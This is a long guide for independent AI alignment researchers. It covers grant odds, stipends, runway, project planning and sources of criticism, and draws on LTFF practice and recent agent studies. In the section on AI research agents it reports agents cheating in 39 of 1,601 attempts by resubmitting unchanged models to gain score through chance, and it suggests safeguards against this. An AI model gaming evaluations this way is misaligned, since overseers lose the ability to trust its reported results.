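The true chance is lower because the decisions are not independent. A vague plan or a missing reference will put off all three reviewers. Suppose half of applicants are strong and have a 60% chance at each funder, while the other half are weak and have a 14.8% chance. The average is still 37.4%. Strong applicants get at least one grant from three attempts about 94% of the time, and weak ones about 38% of the time, for an average of 66%. In the extreme case, every funder accepts the same 37.4% of people and refuses everyone else, so applying three times does not help.

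These two groups are invented, but decisions in this field are probably closely linked. Lightcone Commons takes in applications from the LTFF, the funding site Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so the same reviewers may judge a person's applications to all of them. Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, is an evaluator on Lightcone Commons, runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and advises TAIF. The money is linked too, since Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022 and Moskovitz is now one of the largest donors to Lightcone Commons.

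The field is also small enough that reviewers know many of the applicants. One reader of EA Funds' notice about the LTFF's closure expected many recipients of its last grants to be friends or former colleagues of the grantmakers, and thought this was inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. An applicant without such connections probably has a below-average chance of being funded, and should apply to at least one funder outside this circle.

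### How much to ask for

Habryka's rule for LTFF stipends was to take what the person could earn in industry and subtract 30%. He also thought that self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more, to cover health insurance, payroll taxes, administration and other things that an employer usually handles. If both adjustments apply to someone who could earn $180,000:

- industry pay less 30% is $126,000;
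- adding 20% gives $151,200;
- adding 40% gives $176,400.

At the upper end the two adjustments almost cancel out, and the grant is worth 98% of the salary.

Most grantees probably didn't get the second adjustment, for benefits. According to Parikh's appendix on stipends in the same 2023 report, managers commonly offered about 70% of what they expected a person to earn for similar industry work where that person would live, especially if the person was new and unproven. The appendix includes no added percentage for benefits, which on a $180,000 salary would be worth $25,200 to $50,400 a year.

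Turner's $220,000 is consistent with either calculation. It corresponds to industry pay of roughly $224,000 to $262,000 with both adjustments, or about $314,000 with the 30% cut alone. All of these are plausible, since Parikh wrote that some grantees could have earned more than $400,000 at AI companies. Habryka said he was rethinking stipends after the collapse of FTX, and thought it might be right to cut them substantially and accept losing some talented people.

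In practice an LTFF manager compared the applicant's request with the 70% figure and usually left it alone if the two were close. Managers were more likely to reduce a high request than to raise a low one, so an applicant who forgot to include tax and insurance could not count on anyone to correct the mistake. TAIF and the evaluators on Lightcone Commons don't have to follow either version, but the 70% figure is a reasonable starting point, with any self-employment costs on a separate line so that reviewers can see them.

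One reader asked why the LTFF used industry pay as its standard when most of these people were doing work closer to academic research. A commenter answered that professors get part of their reward in prestige and tenure, which the fund could not offer.

Habryka wanted a stipend rule that applicants could work out for themselves. He wanted stipends high enough that talented people wouldn't take industry jobs instead, but low enough not to attract people who expected little supervision and thought they could get away without much visible progress.

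He gave no figures for how often this happened, and the 30% cut seems a weak defence against it. The cut discourages people who would work equally hard in either place and care mainly about money, but it does little to stop somebody who intends to do almost nothing, since 70% of a good salary is an excellent deal for almost no work. References, evidence of past work and payment in stages are better protection. An honest applicant can help by offering dates on which a named person will review their work.

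#### Tax, insurance and computing

In the United States, employers pay payroll taxes of 7.65% on top of most salaries, and self-employed people pay that share as well as their own. The extra share comes to about $9,000 a year on $126,000. Habryka's 20% uplift would be $25,200, which leaves about $16,000 for health insurance, accounting and unpaid sick days. The 40% uplift would be harder to justify in a country with public health insurance.

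The tax on a grant depends on the country and on what the recipient signs. Lightcone Commons uses a nonprofit for charitable grants and a separate company that draws up contracts for other recipients. A tax office may treat the two differently. Applicants should find out which arrangement is likely to apply to them and talk to an accountant before deciding how much to request, because it is usually too late to ask for more afterwards.

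Conceptual researchers need little computing. For empirical researchers, the cost depends mostly on how many hours the machines run. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, renting one graphics processor for 40 hours a week costs $2,600 over six months, and running it day and night for the same period costs almost $11,000. Computing belongs on its own line in the budget because reviewers compare the stipend with a salary, and because a researcher who pays for computing out of living expenses will be tempted to run too few experiments.

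Applicants to Lightcone Commons should also say what they would do with less money. Each funder there can set a different limit on how much to give a project, so someone who asks for $90,000 may get $40,000. A reviewer can more easily support the smaller grant if the application explains what the first four months would produce.

### Runway and when to apply again

Runway is how many months a person can live on the money they have. The LTFF's borderline list includes a $60,000 stipend for six months. If a quarter of it goes to tax and a separate grant line covers computing, $45,000 is left. Someone who spends $6,000 a month, including insurance, then has a runway of seven and a half months, only six weeks longer than the project.

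The latest safe date to apply for the next grant is the date the current money runs out, minus the time it takes to get a decision and receive the new money. In 2022 that wait might have been five or six weeks. After the first round, Habryka expects Lightcone Commons to take about two months on average to decide, and says the money should arrive within a month of the decision, which makes about three months in all. But somebody who applied just after the first deadline in August 2026 had to wait five months for a decision and another month for the money.

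| Monthly spending | Runway on $45,000 | Apply by, if the wait is 3 months | Apply by, if the wait is 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,500 | 10 months | Month 7 | Month 4 |
| $6,000 | 7.5 months | Middle of month 5 | Middle of month 2 |
| $7,500 | 6 months | Month 3 | The day the grant starts |

The last column also applies to someone who wants enough time to be refused once and apply again, at three months per application. A researcher who spends $6,000 a month and expects a six-month wait would have to write the next application after about six weeks of work, with almost nothing to show. A short grant can therefore be harder on a newcomer than it looks. A full-year grant at the same rate would provide $90,000 after tax, enough for 15 months, so the researcher could wait until the end of month 9 to apply. If the funder will not pay for a year, spending less or having three or four months'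 expenses saved would help in much the same way. People who can do neither should probably keep some paid work.

Researchers may eventually be able to get money faster through Lightcone Commons, which lets funders give chosen people, called direct grantors, a budget to spend without waiting for the round. If a project they fund wins $10,000 or more in the next round, the first $10,000 repays a grantor who advanced that sum. A researcher can therefore start work, or avoid a gap between grants, while the evaluators are still reading. Habryka planned only a limited number of direct grants in the first round, but hoped that most successful applicants would eventually get at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying.

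Funders' own finances can upset these plans. In July 2023 the LTFF had reserves of about $993,000 after spending about $1 million a month that spring, so it had roughly one month of runway. When the managers put the weaker grants on hold, some applicants were left without news. One who had applied at the end of April wrote that they had emailed twice over four months and heard nothing. A fund manager apologised and said the team had missed the emails. TAIF's starting money would also have lasted about a month at the LTFF's 2023 rate of spending, so anyone who depends on a second grant from TAIF should ask, before the first one runs out, how much money it has left.

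## Choosing a problem and planning the work alone

A researcher who starts a grant without a supervisor has to decide alone how much to study before trying to produce anything, how many areas to try, whether to work with arguments or experiments, and when to give up on an idea. A supervisor would normally make these choices, or could at least veto them. Most of the evidence about them comes from individuals' accounts of their own experience.

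### Study first or start a project

Advice on upskilling differs mainly over how long someone should study before starting a project. The argument for studying first is that beginners often don't know what they are missing. Someone who goes straight into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, may not notice that a standard algorithm is clipping the rewards they carefully designed and undoing that work. They may also not know that free tools can plot the training curves they are trying to read from raw numbers. A good course teaches these things in a sensible order.

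People who prefer to start with a project argue that researchers can't tell which parts of a textbook matter until they need them for a problem. They add that six months of exercises produce nothing anyone else can use. Some mentors in interpretability suggest spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. That schedule suits a subject with quick experiments, but the mathematics for conceptual research may take much longer to learn.

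Jay Bailey had been a software engineer for three and a half years and knew almost no machine learning before the upskilling grant he describes in *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*. The LTFF paid him 75% of his contractor salary for six months, plus money for tutors and computing. He had planned to finish a full linear algebra course before touching PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. People at AI Safety Support, which also administered his grant, and at the labs he hoped to join helped him cut such prerequisites, and he learned the mathematics alongside the programming.

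He aimed for about 25 hours of concentrated work a week and managed about 20, ranging from 15 to 30. In the first couple of months he reproduced several reinforcement learning algorithms. By then he saw that he needed to learn transformers, the type of network behind language models. His plan had set aside time for a subfield he would choose later, so he could switch without abandoning the plan. After five months he won a place on the SERI MATS programme, and he thought he probably would not have got in without the switch.

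Bailey can't know what would have happened otherwise, and people whose grants led nowhere have less reason to write about them. Still, his experience supports a compromise between the two kinds of advice, since he studied for months but kept building things to test his understanding. He also paid for tutors, who made up for some of the missing supervision.

Someone who has studied for too long has usually finished many courses but built little with what they learned. Bailey later decided that one of his linear algebra textbooks had been far more rigorous than he needed. Someone who has studied too little gets stuck when an experiment fails, because they can't tell whether the idea or the code was wrong.

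### One area or several

Bailey's second report, *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, is mostly about choosing the wrong area. At SERI MATS he could have worked on evaluations, which test what AI models can do, but he doubted that governments or companies would act on the results. He chose a different mentor and afterwards moved into interpretability. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-4, and governments and companies began to take evaluations seriously.

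Bailey accepted six months of funding for an interpretability project before finding out whether the work suited him. During a two-week research sprint, his teammate did most of the work in the first week. When they split up, Bailey had no idea how to continue and gave up after a couple of days. He concluded that interpretability research was not for him.

He struggled to put in the hours and blamed his productivity, but later realised that he hadn't known how to start. He also put off asking his collaborator, Joseph Bloom, for information because he thought a cleverer person wouldn't need it.

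They solved the problem by having Bailey do the engineering tasks that Bloom had been postponing. This sped up the project even though Bailey was worse at both research and engineering, and Bailey used invented numbers to explain why. Suppose that in an hour Bloom can do five times as much research as Bailey and twice as much engineering. An hour of Bailey's engineering then saves Bloom half an hour, in which Bloom can do two and a half times as much research as Bailey would have done in the full hour.

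Trying several areas eventually helped Bailey. The UK government's AI task force hired him to work on evaluations, the area he had left. Changing areas has gone less well for other people, and Richard Möhn, another alignment researcher, regretted it. A short trial of several areas, like the one the LTFF paid for in 2023, takes much less time than six months in the wrong one. Writing down the reason for choosing an area also helps. Bailey had rejected evaluations because he thought nobody would act on them, so he knew to reconsider once people did.

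### Conceptual or empirical work

*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* sets out a routine for conceptual research that requires no equipment:

1. Take a complete proposal for building a safe and useful AI system, and find the fundamental reason it cannot work.
2. After breaking about five, invent one or two proposals and break those too.
3. Turn each failure into a broad claim, such as that no proposal can work unless it has a certain feature, and then try to refute the claim.

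Someone who spent about ten years on these problems advises beginners to work on complete proposals, because a person studying one component can always assume that another component deals with the hard part. The same person advises reading very little, on the grounds that the field has not yet worked out what its problems are, but gave no evidence for this advice. A beginner working alone may also misunderstand a sound proposal and wrongly conclude that it fails, so somebody else should check at least a few of the supposed failures.

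Experiments correct some mistakes without anyone's help. *retrospective 12 sic months since miri* describes how a researcher who had left MIRI collected ideas from conversations for weeks and became restless about writing so little code. Mikita Balesni, an evaluations researcher at Apollo Research, offered to spend a weekend building a first version of the experiment with them. That version showed that the basic idea worked and what to do next. The weekend with an experienced colleague seems to have helped the researcher more than another month of thinking would have.

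A conceptual researcher should worry if several months pass without anyone, themselves included, finding a mistake in their ideas, because the ideas may be too vague to be wrong. An empirical researcher, by contrast, can produce results every week that would not change anyone's view of what makes alignment difficult. Someone with no critic should probably start with experiments, even if they eventually want to do conceptual work.

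### Routines in place of an institution

Andy Matuschak, who designs software to help people think and learn, faced similar choices outside alignment. He had worked at Apple and the education nonprofit Khan Academy before going independent in 2019. *Reflections on 2020 as an independent researcher* (Matuschak, 2021) describes his second year alone. A grant from Emergent Ventures had covered his first year, and by the end of the second, monthly donations from readers roughly matched a graduate student's fellowship.

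Donors expected updates, and Matuschak caught himself thinking about his next report and wanting it to be good news. He responded by writing mainly about what was confusing, frustrating or not working, which his collaborator Michael Nielsen called "anti-marketing". He also published the working notes in which he did most of his daily thinking. He judged the notes more by whether unusual people got in touch than by how many people read them.

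He also made a habit of asking himself how much money he could usefully spend on his work in a year. In early 2019 his answer was a few tens of thousands of dollars, and two years later it was a million or two. He didn't have that much money, but the larger answer showed that he understood the work better, because he could now imagine what a team would do. An alignment researcher could ask the same question every few months without needing anyone else's opinion.

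He had less success dividing his time between programming and theory. The two required different states of mind, and neither splitting his days nor splitting his weeks worked well. He concluded that he might have to spend months on one at a time, which made his feedback very slow. In March 2020 he wrote a list of research questions, then began building software to study them. Nine months later the software had taken most of his time and he had made little progress on the questions. He compared this to building a grand new observatory before he had seen all he could with the old one.

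None of Matuschak's routines replaced having colleagues. When he discussed a new idea with a broad audience, people responded to its most familiar parts and pulled him back towards what everyone already thought. Nielsen would instead deliberately press on the vague parts, where the new idea was. Matuschak envied the intellectual company of a good academic field and doubted that independent research was a stable long-term career.

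He also had savings, a wife with a good income and years of professional experience, so a newcomer on a six-month grant can't copy him exactly. His nine months of building would outlast the grant. His reporting habits take little effort, though, and should suit anyone who has to write to a funder.

### What AI research agents change

AI agents, models that can run programs and carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, now do much of the building that took up Matuschak's year. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can also do the rest of the research. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for the model and separate credits for graphics processors. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they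 would for a leading conference.

The agents searched the literature, fixed faults in their computing set-up and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The engineering went better than most collaborators expected, as nine of the eleven had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

The authors scored one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' early ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents had tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the authors later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Neither agent started over, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

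Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclosed that some of the core team had publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself without limit. But they repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, so these results could soon be out of date.

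Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, found agents much more successful on problems with a clear score. They chose ten measurable faults in AI models, including deception and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, inventing ways to retrain a small model. The agents' score on each test was the share of the possible improvement they achieved:

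(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Retraining that raises a model's score from 60% to 80% achieves half of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores for each fault with a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on even one test scored zero overall. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

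For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults, submitting 30 in total. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

The comparison favoured the agents because the people could not see how their ideas performed and try again, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which luck could inflate. No human idea scored above zero on three of the seven faults. Chen and colleagues acknowledged these problems and did not treat the result as a direct contest. They first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then narrowed the claim in a later title to faults that researchers already understand well.

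An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of graphics processors, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours. An independent researcher could pay for such a run out of a modest grant.

They would have to watch the agents, though. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get a better score through random variation. A researcher can guard against this by deciding beforehand how many runs will count and keeping one test hidden from the agents.

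### Projects that still suit one person

A lone researcher has little reason to spend six months raising scores on well-known public tests. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed people on a well-specified problem: training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Companies can run far more of these agents than an individual can.

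One person can still build a test for a fault that has no test yet. Chen and colleagues pointed out that agents have nothing to optimise when a fault is new or rare, and suggested that people choose or build the tests. To build a good test, someone has to notice odd behaviour, work out what would count as the same behaviour elsewhere and rule out innocent explanations. A small model and a few hundred examples are enough for this.

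Checking published fixes is another good choice. Chen and colleagues did not examine whether their improvements last after extensive later training on other tasks, and they tested general ability only on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. A researcher could fill one of these gaps by using the published code and reusing most of the set-up.

Small projects can also be useful when they fail. On Manifund, someone new to safety research asked for $2,500 to live on during a solo project of about three weeks. The applicant wrote that if the project failed, the most likely reason would be that imitation of style, differences between subject areas or errors in the evaluation explained the effect better. Any of these findings would still rule out a plausible explanation. A Manifund staff member approved the project and said such small, fast technical grants were a good fit for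 the site.

Conceptual research is harder to judge as a solo project. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that alignment depends on vague tasks that people struggle to check, so an automated programme could produce convincing work with serious errors that nobody notices. This is a reason for people to keep doing such work themselves. But a person working alone can make the same kind of error, so conceptual projects suit one person only if someone else will check them.

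### When to change direction

Matuschak came from the technology industry, where a problem still unsolved after a few dozen hours of thought is usually worth dropping. In research, he would feel he had been stuck forever after only a few tens of hours, although foundational ideas might take hundreds or thousands. Someone who leaves a software job for alignment may also feel stuck too soon.

Both agents in the Kirgis study dropped their early ideas too soon and kept their later ones too long. One planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on one after five hours. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, concluded that no approach of that general kind could work, and kept to that conclusion for the rest of the project despite repeated criticism.

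Before dropping an idea, a researcher should check that the test was large enough to detect a real effect. Suppose a method raises a model's success rate from 50% to 60%, and the researcher tests the model on 50 questions with the method and 50 without. At the usual 5% significance threshold, the test will detect the improvement only about 17% of the time, so a null result is very weak evidence against the method. With 400 questions in each group, the test will detect the improvement about 80% of the time.

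A deadline makes it easier to avoid staying on a problem too long. The researcher writes down in advance the result they expect by then and what they will do if they don't get it, and allows one stronger test before changing course.

### A six-month plan

Suppose a software engineer who knows the basics of machine learning has a grant from 4 January to 2 July 2027. They want to find out whether a fix for a language model's sycophancy lasts after the model learns something unrelated. At Bailey's 20 hours a week, with two weeks off, they have 480 hours.

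| Date | What should exist | What would change or end the project |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | A search of recent papers, and two people who have agreed to read drafts | Someone has already answered the question: ask them what remains open, and choose again within a week |
| 29 January | A small model that a published method has made less sycophantic | No improvement: try simpler methods until 12 February, then end the project if none works |
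| 26 February | A pilot that trains this model on arithmetic and tests it for sycophancy before and after, on 400 questions each time | The score moves by less than 7 percentage points, which could be chance: repeat once with ten times more arithmetic. If it still barely moves, study how much training the fix can survive |
| 26 March | The full experiment on two models | The models disagree: limit the claim to one and look for the reason |
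| 30 April | A test of whether the later training simply made the model worse at everything | It did: drop the claim about sycophancy and report the general damage |
| 28 May | A complete draft with both readers | A reader finds a flaw that would take more than three weeks to fix: publish the data and explain the flaw |
| 2 July | A public write-up with code | The grant ends |

The full experiment needs 48 training runs: two models, with and without the fix, at four amounts of later training, each repeated three times. If a run takes an hour and a graphics processor costs $2.50 an hour, the experiment costs $120. Ten times as many runs, to allow for pilots and mistakes, would cost only $1,200. Agents can write most of the training code, but the researcher should read a sample of the model's answers at every check, because a fault in the test can produce a wrong score.

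Most of April is open apart from the final test, so the researcher can follow up something unexpected, as Bailey did with transformers. On 26 March they should write down which project they would choose if they were starting that day. If it is a different one and the current results are weak, there are still 14 weeks left for a smaller project. A researcher with no savings who expects to wait three months for the next grant should apply by 2 April, with results only up to March. With six weeks of savings, they could apply in mid-May and include April's results.

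A conceptual project can use the same dates with different checks. By 29 January the researcher might have written down why five published proposals fail, and by 26 February someone who knows the subject should have checked two or three of those explanations. If most of the checked explanations rest on misunderstandings, the researcher needs more study or a different kind of work. By 30 April they should have at least one claim precise enough for a critic to refute. Otherwise they should end the project and spend the remaining nine weeks on something an experiment can test.

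## Getting criticism and judging one's own progress

Experiments expose some mistakes quickly, but an experiment can work and still not have been worth running. In the comments on eggsyntax's *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (2025), a conference paper reviewer wrote that they often see results that are correct but not interesting, a problem that usually has its own box on the review form.

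Conceptual researchers often lack even the quick corrections that experiments give. A reader can point to the gap in a bad proof, but much of the work before any proof is choosing definitions, which can be unhelpful but not false. A researcher may not discover that a definition is unhelpful until they try to prove or build something with it, and they can spend months refining it before then.

### Altair's year on optimisation

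Alex Altair, a former software engineer, described what this was like for him in 2022 in *My first year in AI alignment*. He had studied mathematics and physics before dropping out of university, and had hardly done any mathematics since. Early in the year he took an introductory course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, which ended with a four-week project. He decided to work out what optimisation is, or roughly what it means for a system to steer the world towards particular outcomes. He knew this was ambitious and wanted to see what would happen.

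He made a lot of progress in the four weeks, so he carried on, alternating between research and a write-up that kept growing. After a few more months he decided he wanted to do this work long term, and set aside some weeks to read other researchers' agendas and think about his next project. In December he considered whether to spend several more months on the optimisation project or publish a short version and move on.

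By then he had explained the theory to people several times. Nobody reacted as he would have expected if the ideas were fundamentally wrong. A few had specific questions or criticisms, which he could answer. But the usual response was "huh, neat", and nobody told him they could use the idea in their own research. He then tried to use it himself on other alignment problems, with inconclusive results, and he counted that as evidence against the theory being useful.

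Altair listed a few possible signs that he was doing well: the number of posts he wrote, the theorems he proved and how often people praised his work. He hadn't proved a theorem all year, and he treated the shortage of such signs as weak evidence that he wasn't doing good research. But people kept saying that research is hard, that nobody should expect results and that he should just keep going. That advice didn't help him judge himself, since a bad researcher would hear it too.

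He was also unsure about smaller decisions, including whether to spend half a year on mathematics textbooks, whether to learn more machine learning, and how much time to spend deciding. His knowledge of his own mathematical ability dated from his student days. He had no research partner, mentor or mentee, which he called an ongoing failure of his own. He thought he was missing quick checks on his ideas and news of opportunities.

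His listeners' failure to find a fault is weak evidence that the theory was right. If each of five casual listeners has a one in five chance of noticing a real mistake, all five will miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and more often if they are following the general idea and not the equations. Their lack of excitement is more informative, because people can usually tell straight away whether a theory would help with the problem they are working on, but they have to check the details to know whether it is correct.

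Altair got better evidence about the value of his work after he published his account. In the comments, one reader said they loved his posts on optimisation and that being able to answer any question about it would be hugely valuable. Another was so unhappy with the existing material that they had started their own synthesis, but they expected his to be better and asked him to share what he had. Altair replied that this helped him see how the work might be valuable. He also summed up the project as two earlier essays on optimisation plus Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces something), with all the equations written out. People who comment on such an account are more likely than most to admire its author, but these two readers wanted to use the theory, which none of his earlier listeners seem to have wanted.

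### Writing for approval

A researcher who lacks feedback can publish often and watch the response, but this has its own risk. Alex Turner, one of the LTFF's early grantees, finished his doctorate in 2022 and wrote about the mistakes he made in its last four years.

When he started working on alignment, he didn't know what to do and felt insecure about his credentials. He decided to become respected first, because other people's feedback was a better guide than his own taste. That seems sensible for a beginner, but he kept seeking respect after the reason for it had gone. He worried about upvotes and winning arguments, and he was afraid that a commenter would tear down a whole post because of one careless detail. When he found a passage by a high-status person confusing, he assumed he had misread it.

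In 2019 another researcher, Daniel Filan, recommended that Turner put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. Turner felt uncomfortable about it and told himself that he should read more papers first. He went back to proving theorems in an area he knew, because it felt good to finish them. By 2022 he thought he should have stopped much earlier. He was still proud of some of the results, including two NeurIPS spotlight papers, but he thought his method for making agents cautious was pointless for aligning highly capable AI. Habryka had published similar doubts about the research in 2019. Turner may have found them easy to discount because he had a grant, upvotes and a growing number of theorems.

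Turner felt this pressure even though he was a doctoral student with a supervisor. An independent researcher probably feels it more, because the next funder may judge them mainly on what they have posted and how people responded to it.

In 2022 Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, brought Turner a theory about how human values form. Turner gave it about a 5% chance of being a direct and reasonably short path to solving alignment. He said that in earlier years he would have waited until he understood every part before discussing it in public. This time he decided to promote it early, although he thought there was a 95% chance that he would end up looking a little silly. Other researchers can do the same by putting a probability next to a speculative claim, so that readers can criticize it without the author having to defend it as settled.

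### Where to get criticism

The table compares the sources open to someone with no supervisor. The waits and costs are rough.

| Source | Good for finding | Often misses | Wait | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum comments | Unclear claims, and earlier work on the same idea | Errors in long arguments, and anything in a post that few people read | Hours or days | Time to write |
| A reviewer the researcher hires | Errors in proofs, methods and explanations | A poor choice of project, if the work is already finished | Two to four weeks | About $500 for 20 pages |
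| A journal or workshop | The same errors, and whether specialists care | Work outside its scope | Months | Often no fee, but travel for a workshop |
| A mentor's occasional call | A direction that has already failed elsewhere | Details that the researcher doesn't mention | Days or weeks to arrange | Free, but hard to get |
| A collaborator | Everyday mistakes and vague thinking | Mistakes that both people make | Minutes or hours | Time spent coordinating, and shared credit |
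| An AI model | Slips in algebra, code and wording | Whether the idea is any good | Minutes | Nothing to about $50 a paper |

#### Forum comments

The founders of the Alignment Forum chose to rely on comments for reviewing research. Pablo (2022), in an entry for the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, quotes their explanation that two decades earlier they might have started a journal or conference, but an online forum could review work faster and more comprehensively. Review has been as fast as they hoped, but less comprehensive. *An alignment journal features and policies*, in which the organisers of a new journal set out their plans, argues that a few papers online attract deep scrutiny while experts seldom review anything except the most popular work.

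A post that gets no comments may be wrong, dull, badly written or just unlucky, and its author can't tell which. *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT* (2025) suggests first writing the simplest version of an idea in a few sentences and seeing how people respond. The conference reviewer advised explaining in the introduction why anyone would care whether the result is true. It probably also helps to ask readers about the step the author trusts least, because they can answer that in five minutes.

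#### Hired and volunteer reviewers

The organisers of ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, tried both unpaid and paid reviewing. For the first issue of its proceedings, they randomly assigned each author two papers by other people to review. According to *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), people often ended up reviewing work outside their expertise, and the issue took more than eight months to appear. Researchers who swap drafts with whoever is available are likely to get reviewers who lack the relevant expertise too.

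For the second issue, the organisers offered about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether positive or negative. The total came to around $850 per paper. The new journal's organisers plan to pay more, and have published a possible formula: $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, plus $100 for each week the review arrives before the deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, submitted one week early, would earn $100 + $400 + $100 = $600.

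An independent researcher can pay readers the same rates privately. Two readers for a 20-page draft would cost $1,000 without bonuses, less than 2% of a $60,000 grant, and an applicant could include this in the budget. Critics may go easy on an author who chooses and pays them. The journal's editors typically invite no more than one reviewer whom the author has suggested, and a researcher can follow the same rule by asking someone else to pick the second reader. Some people, including many government employees and foreign students on visas, can't take the money but may accept a donation to a charity they choose.

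The Unjournal, a nonacademic reviewing service, commissions and publishes evaluations of research in fields such as economics, forecasting and AI governance, and lets anyone suggest a paper, according to its *Research candidates for evaluation*. Technical alignment is mostly outside its scope, though the team was still asking whether to cover more of it in its *Team Discussion* (April 2026).

#### Journals and workshops

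Researchers doing conceptual alignment work have had few places to publish it. Reviewers at traditional journals often don't know the alignment literature, and machine-learning conferences favour results that improve a model's performance. The Alignment Journal, a new journal that grew out of the ILIAD proceedings, is meant to fill this gap. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could now submit. According to its website, the journal pays its reviewers, accepts preprints at any time in any format and publishes a review summary with every paper. The summary gives readers the reviewers' view of the paper's strengths and weaknesses, which its author also needs to know.

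The alignment journal's editors judge papers on correctness, insight and value. *The alignment journal organization personnel and scope* defines value to mean that a paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now, not just something that might be useful one day. Altair's theory might have met that standard for the reader who was writing a worse version of it, but probably not for the people who said "huh, neat".

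The editors also want more negative results, including refutations of published work and attempts at a formal theory that failed for a reason the author can explain. A researcher whose theory fails in the fifth month of a grant could therefore submit an explanation of why it failed.

Many solo projects won't fit the journal, though. The editors plan to decline benchmark papers without review, along with tests of model capabilities that make no theoretical or conceptual advance. Building a new test for a fault in AI models is otherwise a good project for one person, but the researcher would need to attach it to a more general claim or send it elsewhere. In the comments on *An alignment journal coming soon*, the organisers said they had no plans yet to support replications of empirical work. When a reader asked about very speculative philosophy, one organiser replied that even a slight appearance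 of softness could hurt a new technical journal. The most speculative conceptual research, which is hardest to check alone, will probably still depend on forums and friends for criticism.

The journal's organisers hope to eventually get from submission to publication in about a month, but did not expect to manage this at the start. The journal has been open for only a few weeks, so nobody knows how long its reviews will take. Its main funder has paid for the first year.

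Empirical researchers can also submit to the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which announced on 29 October that it would take submissions all year instead of once a year, partly because assigning all reviewers at once meant choosing them more for availability than expertise. Its reviewers concentrate on technical correctness, so they may find an error in an alignment experiment but have no view on whether the experiment matters for safety.

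Workshops are useful mainly for the conversations and the deadline. The Alignment Journal's organisers consider them expensive to attend and poor at separating good papers from bad ones, though running a journal gives them an interest in saying so.

Researchers without an institutional email address may need extra time to submit papers to the many machine-learning venues that use a site called OpenReview. According to the *Submission instructions* for Algorithmic Learning Theory, a conference on the theory of machine learning, moderators can take up to two weeks to approve a new OpenReview account without an institutional address, while accounts with one become active automatically.

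Reviews from journals and conferences usually arrive too late to change a six-month project. A funder's evaluation, if there is one, comes even later. Researchers who want criticism they can use during the grant also need a faster source.

#### Occasional calls with a mentor

An experienced researcher may recognise an idea that has already failed, and may also know things that aren't public yet. Jay Bailey turned away from evaluations shortly before they became important. He didn't know that the group he could have joined was already working on GPT-4, and he later thought that talking to its leader, Beth Barnes, before choosing might have changed his mind.

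A mentor on an occasional call hears only what the researcher chooses to report, and rarely opens the code or reads the proof. The researcher can make better use of the call by sending a page beforehand with the main claim, the biggest doubt about it and the next decision they have to make. One commenter on eggsyntax's guide recommended approaching experts with a polite email that shows one or two brief pieces of work and asks what to do next.

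Regular mentoring usually requires a place on a programme. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes one that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, with a stipend, computing resources, a group of peers and mentoring from OpenAI's staff. Fellows can work remotely. Applicants don't need particular academic credentials, but they need letters of reference, which people who have worked alone may struggle to get. Applications closed on 3 May.

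#### Collaborators

Of these critics, a collaborator sees the most of the work and can object before a mistake wastes a month. Finding one mostly takes effort and luck. Altair admitted he felt "meh" about going well out of his way to have regular research conversations, and wondered whether this was a huge mistake. A commenter on his account had hoped to join a team, at least remotely, but none of their applications succeeded.

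Two people who agree about everything make poor critics of each other. They can take turns spending an hour each week looking for flaws in the other's latest idea. Working in the same room may help too, since software engineers seem to get more comments on their code when they sit near their teammates.

### AI models as critics

An AI model can comment on a long draft within minutes at any hour, but it is hard to know how good its comments are.

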